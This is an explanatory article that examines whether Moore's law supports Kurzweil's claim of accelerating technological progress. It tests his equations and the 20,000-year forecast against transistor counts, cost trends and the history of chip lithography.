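# Moore's Law as Evidence for Accelerating Technological Progress

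## What is the argument from Moore's law to accelerating progress?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who described the trend in the 1960s and 1970s. Many writers have since used this trend as evidence that technological progress in general is accelerating and will continue to accelerate. The best-known version of the argument is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), who used it to forecast that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of progress at the century's start.

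A transistor is an electronic switch that either passes a current or blocks it, and these two states stand for the 1s and 0s with which a computer calculates. Older machines used gears, relays and vacuum tubes instead. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) describes how the switches shrank from thumb-sized vacuum tubes to fly-sized early transistors and then to specks on a chip. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers make chips photographically, by projecting a pattern onto the silicon and using chemistry to add or remove material in the exposed areas. Smaller switches fit more densely, and Moravec notes that they also work faster and use less energy. By the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, just enough for a whole computer.

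### Exponential growth and accelerating growth

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount in every period. One that grows exponentially gains the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays the same. A doubling time of two years corresponds to growth of about 41% a year, since 1.41 × 1.41 is roughly 2. In accelerating growth, also called super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises and the doubling time shortens. In the table, all three start at 100 and increase by the same amount in the first period.

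| Year | Linear (adds 100 every two years) | Exponential (doubles every two years) | Accelerating (doubling time falls from two years to one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| 6 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 500 | 1,600 | 5,250 |
| 10 | 600 | 3,200 | 21,000 |
| Growth over the last two years | 20% | 100% | 300% |

The exponential and accelerating columns are far apart after ten years, but at year 4 the values are 400 and 500, and scatter in the data could easily hide that difference. A short record is therefore poor evidence of whether growth is exponential or accelerating.

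An ordinary chart is not much help either, because both columns climb ever more steeply on it. Researchers use a logarithmic scale instead, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so that the step from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the step from 1,600 to 3,200. If a quantity N starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years N = N₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

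log N = log N₀ + (log 2 / T) × t,

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope depends only on the doubling time T, so a straight line means a constant percentage rate and a steeper line means a higher one. In the exponential column every step adds 0.30 to the base-10 logarithm. The steps in the accelerating column add 0.30, 0.40, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.60, and the line bends upward. In the caption to a chart of computing power since 1900, Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, gives the same rule for reading it.

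The word "accelerating" is ambiguous here, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning is used. The exponential column gains 100 in the first two years, then 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. This is acceleration in absolute terms, although the percentage growth rate stays constant. Kurzweil uses the word in both ways. He contrasts a "historical exponential view" of technology with the "intuitive linear" view that he attributes to most forecasters. Within the same few paragraphs he also claims "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, but evidence against the linear view does not establish this stronger claim.

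Exponential growth can also be slow. A blogger at Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but too slowly to make anyone rich. Kevin Kelly adds on his blog, The Technium, that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart always seems to take off "just about now", whenever the chart happens to end. The table shows this effect. Half of the final value in the exponential column arrives in the last two years, and the same would be true if the table stopped at year 6.

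### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea that technological progress is accelerating predates the first integrated circuits, which Kurzweil dates to around 1958. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend and colleague, who died in February 1957, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers, including Kurzweil, print it as von Neumann's own words. It doesn't mention computers and is not evidence about them.

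In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, John von Neumann himself wrote of an "accelerating industrial revolution". His theme was that this revolution had already reached a limit in the geographical and political room that had made it safe. He explicitly did not mean a limit to technological progress itself.

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to make computers see. He found them far too slow and began to ask when machines would match the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that in 1974 he charted transistor prices, which were $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. A hundredfold fall in ten years means that the price halved about every 18 months. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he plotted the falling cost of computing and projected that a machine equivalent to the brain would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. When he updated the chart in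 the 1990s, he concluded that the decline had become faster.

Moravec had extended Moore's law considerably by replacing the number of transistors on a chip with price-performance, the amount of computation per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. This measure let him take the record back to mechanical calculators. By his account, calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, and a given sum bought a million times more of it in 1980 than in 1940. Those figures work out to one doubling every four years in the first period and every two years in the second. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

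Kurzweil adopted the claim of a rising growth rate somewhat later. In *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil 2001), a talk from June 1995, he said that calculators and computers since 1890 make "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart, with a doubling every 18 months. He called this Moore's law, extending the name well beyond transistor counts, and briefly mentioned a broader law of his own about the quickening pace of technology. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced the law of accelerating returns. By the 2001 essay he was describing a curve instead of a straight line, with doublings every three years early in the twentieth century and every year at its end. A gentle curve can look straight, so the two descriptions may rest on similar data, but only the later one supports a claim of accelerating growth.

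### The four claims

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that the products of technological progress speed up further progress, so that its rate grows exponentially. As an argument from computer hardware it has four parts:

1. Computing hardware has grown exponentially.
2. Its growth rate has risen, so that doubling times have shortened.
3. The rate has risen because better computers help people to make better computers.
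4. Technology in general behaves in the same way.

Kurzweil argues in the opposite direction, from a general law to computing. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, holds that every evolutionary process uses the methods of one stage to create the next, and presents the growth of computing as one case among many. Someone who already accepts the general law can use it to explain the hardware record, but someone who doubts it has to start from the record and ask how far up the list the data reach.

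Both the exponential growth of hardware and the rise in its growth rate can be measured, though the results depend on what one measures. Kurzweil considers transistor counts too narrow a measure because they leave out speed. When the number of transistors doubles in 24 months and each runs twice as fast, computing power quadruples, which is equivalent to doubling every year. He also expected Moore's law in the strict sense to end by 2019 and another technology to replace flat silicon chips, as earlier ones had replaced tubes and relays. In his view, any single technology grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off in an S-curve, but the succession of technologies keeps growth exponential. An end to the doubling of transistors would therefore not by itself refute him. The steady growth of transistor counts also supports his argument less than people often suppose, because it concerns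 only one technology in the series.

The causal claim, that better computers speed up the improvement of computers, is harder to test. Moravec reports that during the 1980s powerful workstations replaced circuit designers' drafting boards, more and more design steps became automatic, and the time to bring a new generation of computer to market fell from two years to less than nine months. But he also points to competition. The industry had come to take a doubling every two years for granted, companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it, and companies that fell behind lost business. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who similarly contended that the trend was just "a set of industry expectations and goals", though Kurzweil himself suspects a deeper cause. Competition, targets and larger budgets could shorten doubling times even if computers were of no use in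 designing computers.

Kurzweil's own equations make the difficulty plain. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes V for the computing power that a unit of money buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the one into the other gives

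dW/dt = c₁c₂W, with the solution W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t).

This feedback operates fully, and it produces ordinary exponential growth. The percentage growth rate is c₁c₂, a constant, so the doubling time never changes. The savings account grows the same way, because its interest also earns interest.

To obtain a rising rate, Kurzweil adds the resources N that society spends on computation and assumes they grow exponentially, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows as dW/dt = c₂NV, and its percentage growth rate becomes c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which rises as fast as spending does. If spending is constant (c₄ = 0), the percentage rate is constant too. Kurzweil describes the growth in spending as another feedback, because cheaper computing attracts more money. In the equations, however, spending depends only on time, so the model assumes the growth in spending that produces the acceleration rather than deriving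 it.

Kurzweil also offers an alternative model with a network effect, in which each piece of knowledge becomes more valuable as total knowledge, W, grows. This adds a term W × log W to the growth rate of knowledge, which also makes the percentage rate rise. He then considers stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W raised to any power above 1. Knowledge then becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil rejects this version because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a finite world and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential.

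*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the word "Singularity" to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Kurzweil's curve never does this. He grants in the 2001 essay that growth rates stay finite throughout, and that the rupture he expects is one that people with present-day minds would experience.

The extension to technology in general is the most important step in the argument and the least supported by measurement. Kurzweil lists other exponential trends, such as DNA sequencing, communications and the shrinking of mechanical parts, and applies the same reasoning to fields whose output is not information. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave at 53 (about 2001), he expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but life expectancy has not risen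 that fast.

Cheaper computing also does not always mean more computing power for each program, even in AI, one of the fields closest to computing. Moravec (1998), writing about his own field in *Power and Presence*, reports that the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while the price of that much computing fell roughly a thousandfold, from some $10 million to about $10,000. Funding per machine shrank as fast as prices did, and the field spread its gain over many more machines.

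### Twenty thousand years of progress

The best-known number in the debate comes from this extension to all technology. Kurzweil states in the 2001 essay that the "paradigm shift rate", meaning the overall rate of technical progress, is doubling about every decade. He concludes that the 21st century will see progress that would take on the order of 200 centuries at the present rate. He does not write out the sum, but it can be reconstructed by assuming that each decade runs at twice the rate of the one before, beginning with a doubled rate in the 2000s.

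| Decade | Rate (2000 = 1) | Years of progress at the rate of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 | 20 |
| 2010s | 4 | 40 |
| 2020s | 8 | 80 |
| 2030s | 16 | 160 |
| 2040s | 32 | 320 |
| 2050s | 64 | 640 |
| 2060s | 128 | 1,280 |
| 2070s | 256 | 2,560 |
| 2080s | 512 | 5,120 |
| 2090s | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Total | | 20,460 |

This simplifies to 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. Two of Kurzweil's other figures confirm that he reasoned this way. He writes that a century of progress will take 25 calendar years, and the table gives 20 + 40 + (5 × 8) = 100. *Escape velocity*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of a later talk, says he expects 10,000 years' worth of change in 90 years and 20,000 in 100. The table gives 10,220 and 20,460.

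The arithmetic is correct, but the total depends on an arbitrary choice about how the doubling is timed within each decade. If the rate doubles at the end of each decade instead of the beginning, the sum is 10,230 years. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The doubling time matters much more. A rate that doubled every twenty years would yield 20 × (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 1,240 years. Half of Kurzweil's total falls in the 2090s, the decade furthest from any data.

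Kurzweil measured the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers. He also assumes that the rate of overall progress doubles every ten years, which does not follow from the hardware data. By his account, computing power doubled every three years up to 1950 and every year around 2000, so the number of doublings per year tripled in half a century. A rate that doubles every decade would have risen 32-fold in that time. The absolute amount of computing power gained each year, by contrast, grew too fast to fit the assumption, because it was doubling annually around 2000. Kurzweil bases the ten-year figure on his reading of how quickly major innovations have followed one another, and he extrapolates further by assuming that it will hold for ten more decades.

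"Progress" also has no unit in this argument. On Kurzweil's schedule, the years from 2000 to 2025 should have brought as much progress as a full century at the rate of 2000, which he estimated to be four times the progress of the entire 20th century. That period has ended, and there is still no agreed way to measure whether this happened.

*How Much Progress?*, a Princeton CITP blog post, applies the assumption to the past. A doubling every ten years means growth of 7% a year. In any series that doubles, each new term is about as large as all the earlier ones together, so the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as the whole time from 1,000,000 B.C. to 1992. The post takes this as proof that the claim must be wildly wrong. Kurzweil has a partial answer, since he wrote that the rate is "currently" doubling every decade and that the acceleration was slower in earlier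 ages. This answers the objection for the Stone Age, but less well for the 20th century. He valued that century at 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which assigns between 30% and 50% of the century's progress to the 1990s, the decade of the web, although the other nine decades included the first electronic computers, the transistor and the chip.

Kurzweil's main evidence for the ten-year figure is the timing of major innovations. He charts the shrinking intervals between them, from several thousand years in early farming societies to a few decades around 1900. A Washington Monthly blog post, *The Singularity* (2005), extends the chart's line, which stopped some thirty years earlier. On that trend, inventions on the scale of agriculture or the telephone should have been arriving about a week apart by September 2005. They were not, so either the trend had already broken, or the list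 counted ever smaller events as major ones the closer it came to the present.

One can also accept such charts without accepting the forecast. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) finds that very simple mathematical functions describe the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years with surprising accuracy. But he sees no reason to expect the enormous speed-up that Kurzweil predicts around the singularity point, and thinks the pace of change will more likely begin a long decline from there.

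## What did Moore predict, and have transistor counts kept to it?

The claim that computing hardware has grown exponentially rests largely on transistor counts, but Moore's forecast began as a claim about cost. In 1965, when he directed research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, integrated circuits were so expensive that almost no one but the armed forces bought them. In a public conversation transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), he recalled wanting to convey that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

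### The cheapest number of components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considers how the cost of each component, such as a transistor or a resistor, depends on the number on a chip. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components lowers the cost of each. But every addition also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that are usable. Beyond some number of components, the falling yield outweighs the saving, and the cost per component rises again.

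A simplified example, which is not Moore's, shows why the cost per component has a minimum. Suppose every chip costs $10 to make and each component has a 2% chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip. A chip with n components works with probability 0.98ⁿ, and each component on a working chip costs 10 / (n × 0.98ⁿ) dollars.

| Components per chip | Yield | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|
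| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 50 | 36% | $0.55 |
| 100 | 13% | $0.75 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.84 |

In this example, the cost per component is lowest at about 50 components per chip, or one divided by the defect rate. If the manufacturer halves the defect rate, that number doubles to about 100. If the defect rate falls by a steady percentage each year, the number therefore grows exponentially, even if the components never shrink.

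Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit. His paper also has a cost curve for 1962, and Ilkka Tuomi reads its minimum as about 10 components in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a critical history published in *First Monday* in 2002. Moore expected the lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth of what it did in 1965.

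Many potential customers thought this impossible. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that only 10 to 20% of individual transistors were usable at the time. Critics reasoned that a circuit of eight would work with a probability of 0.2⁸, or about one in 400,000. This calculation assumes that transistors on the same chip fail independently and as often as those made singly. Moore reported in the 1965 paper that the yields of ordinary integrated circuits were already comparable with those of single transistors, so the critics' estimate was wrong in practice.

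The forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 came from a second set of data. Moore plotted actual chips, from a single transistor in 1959 to a device of about 60 components in Fairchild's laboratory, and saw that the number of components had doubled every year. Sixteen doublings from one component in 1959 give 65,536 in 1975. Tuomi points out that this argument differs from the one about cost because it assumes that existing chips were the cheapest ones. The number of components on the cheapest chip rose fivefold between 1962 and 1965, and at that rate it would have reached only about 11,000 by 1975.

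Moore said in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, that precision had not mattered for his argument. He had extrapolated a thousandfold increase from a handful of data points. There were five, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

### Why one year became two

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reviewed his ten-year forecast as it ended and concluded that complexity had doubled about every year. He divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had about 20 times the area of the first, and finer lines and spacings allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these two factors account for 640-fold growth, but annual doubling implied roughly 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device" advances, which reduced the area wasted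 on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components.

This last factor was about to run out. Intel was developing a memory chip called a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which stores information as packets of charge under tightly packed electrodes and leaves almost no unused space. Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, driven only by larger chips and finer lines.

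Moore rounded the two-year figure. His three factors contributed 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, or about 16 in 16 years. Without the last factor, clever design, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 21 months. Moore later explained that "for simplicity's sake" he had rounded the contribution of clever design to half the total, which changed the doubling time from one year to two.

He was also wrong about when the slowdown would come. He knew of larger CCD memories in development and expected them to sustain annual doubling for about five more years. But stray radiation from the chips' packaging erased stored bits, and Intel brought out no CCD memories after the first. The doubling time lengthened to two years almost at once. If the change came abruptly in 1975, Moore's curve would be too high by a factor of about 5.7 from 1980 onwards, because it includes five doublings in those five years instead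 of two and a half.

The 1965 forecast also probably did not come true as neatly as the 1975 paper suggests. Tuomi examined its last data point, a CCD memory of 16,384 bits. On Moore's chart it appears at about 32,000 components, but the three growth factors multiply to 64,000. Moore later conceded part of this in an Intel interview quoted by the Computer History Museum, saying that the industry had managed nine doublings in ten years instead of the predicted ten. Nine doublings from 60 components give about 31,000, which fits the chart. A miss by a factor of two is small for a thousandfold extrapolation. The chip is weaker evidence for the economic half of the forecast, because Intel sold it for only a few months and it was probably never the cheapest way to buy a component.

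By 1975 the law also described different chips. The 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 chart shows the most complex chips that manufacturers could make. Ethan Mollick (2006), a management researcher then at MIT, noticed that the chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore had left those years blank because no product came close to the potential limit. In 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in *Science* with a caption that no longer restricted it to "complex" circuits, so readers could mistake a line through selected chips for the history of chips in general.

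### Where the 18 months came from

Many accounts give the doubling time as 18 months, but in the 1997 interview Moore denied having said this. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him attributing the figure to Dave House, an Intel manager, who combined a doubling of complexity every two years with the growing speed of transistors. House's figure was therefore for chip performance, not transistor count. Doubling every 18 months is 2/3 of a doubling per year. If performance is the number of transistors multiplied by their speed, the number of transistors accounts for 1/2 and speed for the remaining 1/6, which means speed doubled every six years.

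People then began applying the 18-month doubling period to transistor counts. Tuomi found it on Intel's website in 2002 and in the chip industry's official 2001 technology roadmap, whose own near-term processor forecasts used a three-year doubling period.

The 18-month figure does have some basis in the record, though. In the 1965 paper, Moore expected cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months. In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, an undated interview, he says of the period after his revision that "for a while we were doubling every 18 months". But 18 months is far too short as a long-run doubling time for transistor counts. Tuomi calculated that it would have put some 1.4 billion more transistors on Intel's leading processor of 2000 than the 42 million it had.

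### From 2,250 transistors to 92 billion

The two-year version does much better. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,250 transistors. Nvidia's GB202 of 2025, a graphics processing unit or GPU (a chip that does many calculations in parallel), has 92.2 billion. The ratio is about 41 million, and

log₂(92,200,000,000 / 2,250) ≈ 25.3 doublings.

That averages one doubling every 2.1 years over 54 years. The next table compares the transistor counts of four chips with what doubling exactly every two years from the 4004 would give.

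| Chip | Year | Transistors | Two-year schedule | Years behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 0 |
| Intel Pentium II | 1997 | 7.5 million | 18.4 million | 2.6 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 52 million | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB202 | 2025 | 92.2 billion | 302 billion | 3.4 |

The GB202 has less than a third of the transistors predicted for its release date, but that puts it only 3.4 years behind schedule after more than half a century. Few long-range forecasts in any industry have done as well. The result supports exponential growth over this period but not accelerating growth, since the average doubling time rose from 2.0 years between 1971 and 2000 to 2.3 years between 2000 and 2025.

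The comparison overstates the industry's progress, partly because chips have grown. The 4004 measured about 12 square millimetres, and the GB202 measures about 750. The increase in area accounts for 6 of the 25.3 doublings. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled 19.3 times, or once every 2.8 years. Moore always included chip size in his count, so this doesn't contradict him, but chips cannot keep growing indefinitely.

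The two products are also very different. Intel developed the 4004 for a Japanese maker of desktop calculators, whereas Nvidia sells the GB202 in its most expensive consumer graphics cards. A GPU consists largely of repeated units, and manufacturers can fit more transistors on it than on an ordinary processor of the same size. Intel's current definition of the law, in its *Press Kit*, adds the condition "with minimal rise in cost", which we cannot test by counting transistors on the largest and most expensive chips.

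The result also depends on what counts as a chip. Live Science's *Science history* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors. Its maker, Cerebras, builds a single processor from most of a silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. If the count ends with that chip, transistor counts have doubled every 1.7 years since 1971, well ahead of schedule. The choice between two current products affects the result more than any change in the underlying technology in the last few years.

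### Tuomi's objection

Tuomi argued that Moore's law "never was valid", so people need not ask when it will end. He plotted the transistor counts of all Intel's microprocessors up to the late 1990s, including minor versions, and fitted separate trends to successive periods. In the first decade the count doubled about every 22 months, though very irregularly. After the introduction of the 80386 family it doubled about every 33 months, and for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it doubled every 54 months.

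Taken in order, these numbers suggest a steep slowdown, which seems to contradict an average doubling time of two years over the whole period to 2000. Much of the conflict comes from Tuomi's method. Mollick notes that Intel followed its 486 processor of 1989 with faster versions in 1990 and 1991 that had the same number of transistors. Each such version adds a later point to Tuomi's data without adding transistors, which flattens the trend within a family, but much of the growth occurs between families.

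The doubling time also depends on the date assigned to each chip. Tuomi describes a rise from 275,000 transistors on 80386 chips in 1988 to 1.4 million on a version of the 80486 at the end of 1992, which implies a doubling about every two years. But Intel launched the 80386 in 1985 with the same count, and counting from that year gives three years. Tuomi himself warns that moving chips along the time axis can produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the choice of dates affects his own doubling times as well.

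The longer record is also evidence against 54 months having become the usual doubling time, although Tuomi did not offer it as a forecast. At that rate, the Pentium II's 7.5 million transistors in 1997 would have grown to about 560 million on a leading chip in 2025, but the GB202 has 165 times as many.

Tuomi attributed the recovery around 2000 to manufacturers building cache into processors. Cache is a small, fast memory that earlier designs kept on separate chips, and memory packs transistors far more densely than processing circuits do. Intel's original 300 MHz Celeron of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with built-in cache a few months later had 19 million. The added transistors count toward the chip's total, but they are little evidence of progress in making transistors, since the industry could already have produced those memory cells on another chip.

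Memory chips avoid this problem because their design changes little from one generation to the next. Mollick analysed 43 memory chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. This trend accounted for 76% of the variation. His measure excludes growth in chip size, so it is strong evidence that the technology itself was improving at close to the two-year rate during some of the years in which Tuomi found processor counts lagging.

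Tuomi is right about the 18-month version, the irregular doublings and the law's shifting meaning. But his evidence does not overturn the looser claim that counts doubled about every two years on average, which is what matters for the argument about exponential growth.

Moore's 2006 essay suggests why the industry could catch up after falling behind. He writes that manufacturers used to introduce a new generation of technology about every three years, each with twice the density of the last. Once they recognised this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their rivals. Moore attributes the faster pace of miniaturisation, which lasted for a time, to competition and a shared target, and does not mention faster computers speeding up the work here.

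### The slowdown since about 2010

Intel acknowledged a slower pace in July 2015, when its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said he expected advances in chip manufacturing about every two and a half years instead of every two (Fortune, 2015). He treated this as another adjustment like Moore's in 1975.

Comparing two chips of the same type shows the change more clearly than the long average from the 4004. Nvidia's largest graphics chip of 2010, the GF100, had about 3 billion transistors. The count doubled 4.9 times in the 15 years between it and the GB202, or about once every three years. Average growth since 2000 looks faster only because the comparison starts with a general-purpose processor and ends with a GPU, so part of the growth comes from changing the product.

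In September 2022, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, insisted that it was alive. Each had a commercial interest in his answer, since Huang was defending high prices for new graphics cards and Gelsinger was asking investors to pay for new Intel factories. Late in 2023, Gelsinger put the effective doubling time closer to three years, which agrees with the comparison of the two Nvidia chips. Fortune (2024) said that "strictly speaking" the law no longer holds, but added that chipmakers now get more out of each chip through better software and designs for specific tasks.

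The newest manufacturing processes bring fairly small gains in transistor density. Their names, such as "2 nanometre", no longer give the size of any part of a transistor, so manufacturers' claims about density are more informative. The last column shows how long density would take to double if a manufacturer achieved the same gain every two years.

| Process | Compared with the company's | Claimed gain in density | Implied doubling time |
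|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | N3E | at least 15% | up to 10 years |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | up to 30% | at least 5 years |
| Samsung SF2 | second 3-nanometre process | about 5% | over 25 years |

All three processes had reached production by 2026. The figures are the manufacturers' own and cover single steps, and each company measures density in its own way, so the table can't be used to rank them. The table also omits other benefits, such as lower power use. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, claims that N2 needs 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. But none of the three steps comes close to the doubling per generation that Moore described. Further growth in transistor counts on that scale has to come mostly from making larger chips or joining several chips in one package, and both use more silicon.

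### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Using more silicon would matter little if silicon were cheap. The cost of a transistor is roughly the cost of an area of usable silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. In the 2006 essay, Moore compared the business to selling land. He said the price of finished silicon had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the industry, so every gain in density made transistors cheaper. By then the average transistor cost about 100 billionths of a dollar, down from the one cent that Moravec recorded for 1970. This is a 100,000-fold fall, or a halving about every two years.

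Huang argued in 2022 that the price of silicon is no longer steady. New processes need more steps and much more expensive machines, and if a finished wafer costs 15% more and holds 15% more transistors, the cost per transistor stays the same. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented figures in 2023 indicating that the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012, with the 28-nanometre generation of chips. Intel had claimed in 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling, because density was rising fast enough to outweigh the higher cost of wafers.

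Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because chipmakers negotiate wafer prices privately and rarely publish their yields. The answer may also differ between companies, and for the same process as its defect rate falls after the first year. But a density gain of 15% can offset only a small rise in wafer prices, far less than a doubling could. Huang's position is therefore more plausible for the newest processes than it would have been for those of the 1990s. If he is right, the 1965 version of the law, which described the cheapest way to buy a component, has weakened more than the transistor counts suggest.

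## How did chips keep shrinking, and why did processor speed fall behind?

Transistor density grew mainly because manufacturers learned to print smaller features on silicon. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so each generation of chips brought more transistors and faster processors. Transistors have kept shrinking since then, but the speed of a single processor has grown far more slowly.

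### Printing a circuit with light

A manufacturer builds a chip in dozens of layers on a wafer of very pure silicon. Alison Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes the work on a layer, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine coats the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material.
2. A second coating, the photoresist, goes on top. It reacts to light.
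3. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the pattern of the layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the photoresist.
4. The light makes the exposed photoresist soluble, and a developer washes it away.
5. Gases or liquids etch the film where the photoresist has gone.
6. Where the design requires it, a beam of charged atoms changes how well the silicon conducts. The manufacturer then strips off the remaining photoresist.

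The whole process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months. But one exposure prints every feature in its field at once, and takes no longer for a billion features than for a thousand. Shrinking the pattern therefore adds transistors without adding exposures, which helped make each transistor cheaper.

Light spreads out when it passes through fine openings, and this blurs the image. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, gives the rule for the smallest feature, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

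CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the smallest feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The table combines figures from ASML's *Light and lasers* and *EUV lithography systems*. A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre.

| Light source | Wavelength | Smallest feature |
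|---|---|---|
| Mercury lamp, blue light | 436 nm | 1,000 nm |
| Mercury lamp, ultraviolet | 365 nm | 220 nm |
| Krypton-fluoride laser | 248 nm | 80 nm |
| Argon-fluoride laser | 193 nm | 38 nm |
| Tin plasma, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 13 nm |
| Tin plasma, EUV with a larger aperture | 13.5 nm | 8 nm |

From the first mercury lamps to the argon-fluoride laser, the wavelength fell only 2.3-fold, while the smallest feature shrank 26-fold. Better lenses and a lower k₁ supplied the remaining factor of nearly 12. For example, engineers distorted the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image would come out right. They also put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35. At that aperture, the formula gives a limit of about 36 nm for a single exposure with 193 nm light, so 38 nm features were already close to the smallest the method could print.

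Manufacturers went further by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, each with more widely spaced lines. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* notes that this adds steps and alignment errors. EUV light avoids much of this, but it is very hard to make. In ASML's machines, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. 50,000 times a second, one laser pulse flattens a droplet and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits the light. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The first production machines had an aperture of only 0.33, so a wavelength 14 times shorter made features only about three times smaller.

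The newest machines raise the aperture to 0.55, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses them for selected layers of some of its laptop processors, the first high-volume logic chips made this way. The machines cost up to $350 million each, and TSMC does not plan volume production with them until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*.

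### Fins, sheets and misleading names

Shrinking chips further took more than finer printing, because transistors stopped working well as they got smaller. Current in a transistor flows from a source to a drain through a channel, and the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the flow on or off. In the flat transistors of earlier decades, the gate controlled the channel only from above. As the source and drain moved closer together, current began to leak through underneath even when the transistor was supposed to be off.

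In 2011 Intel introduced transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. In gate-all-around transistors, the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. Samsung began shipping them in 2022, and TSMC adopted them for its N2 process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* explains that the gate's better control of the channel reduces leakage, so manufacturers can make transistors smaller without losing speed or wasting power.

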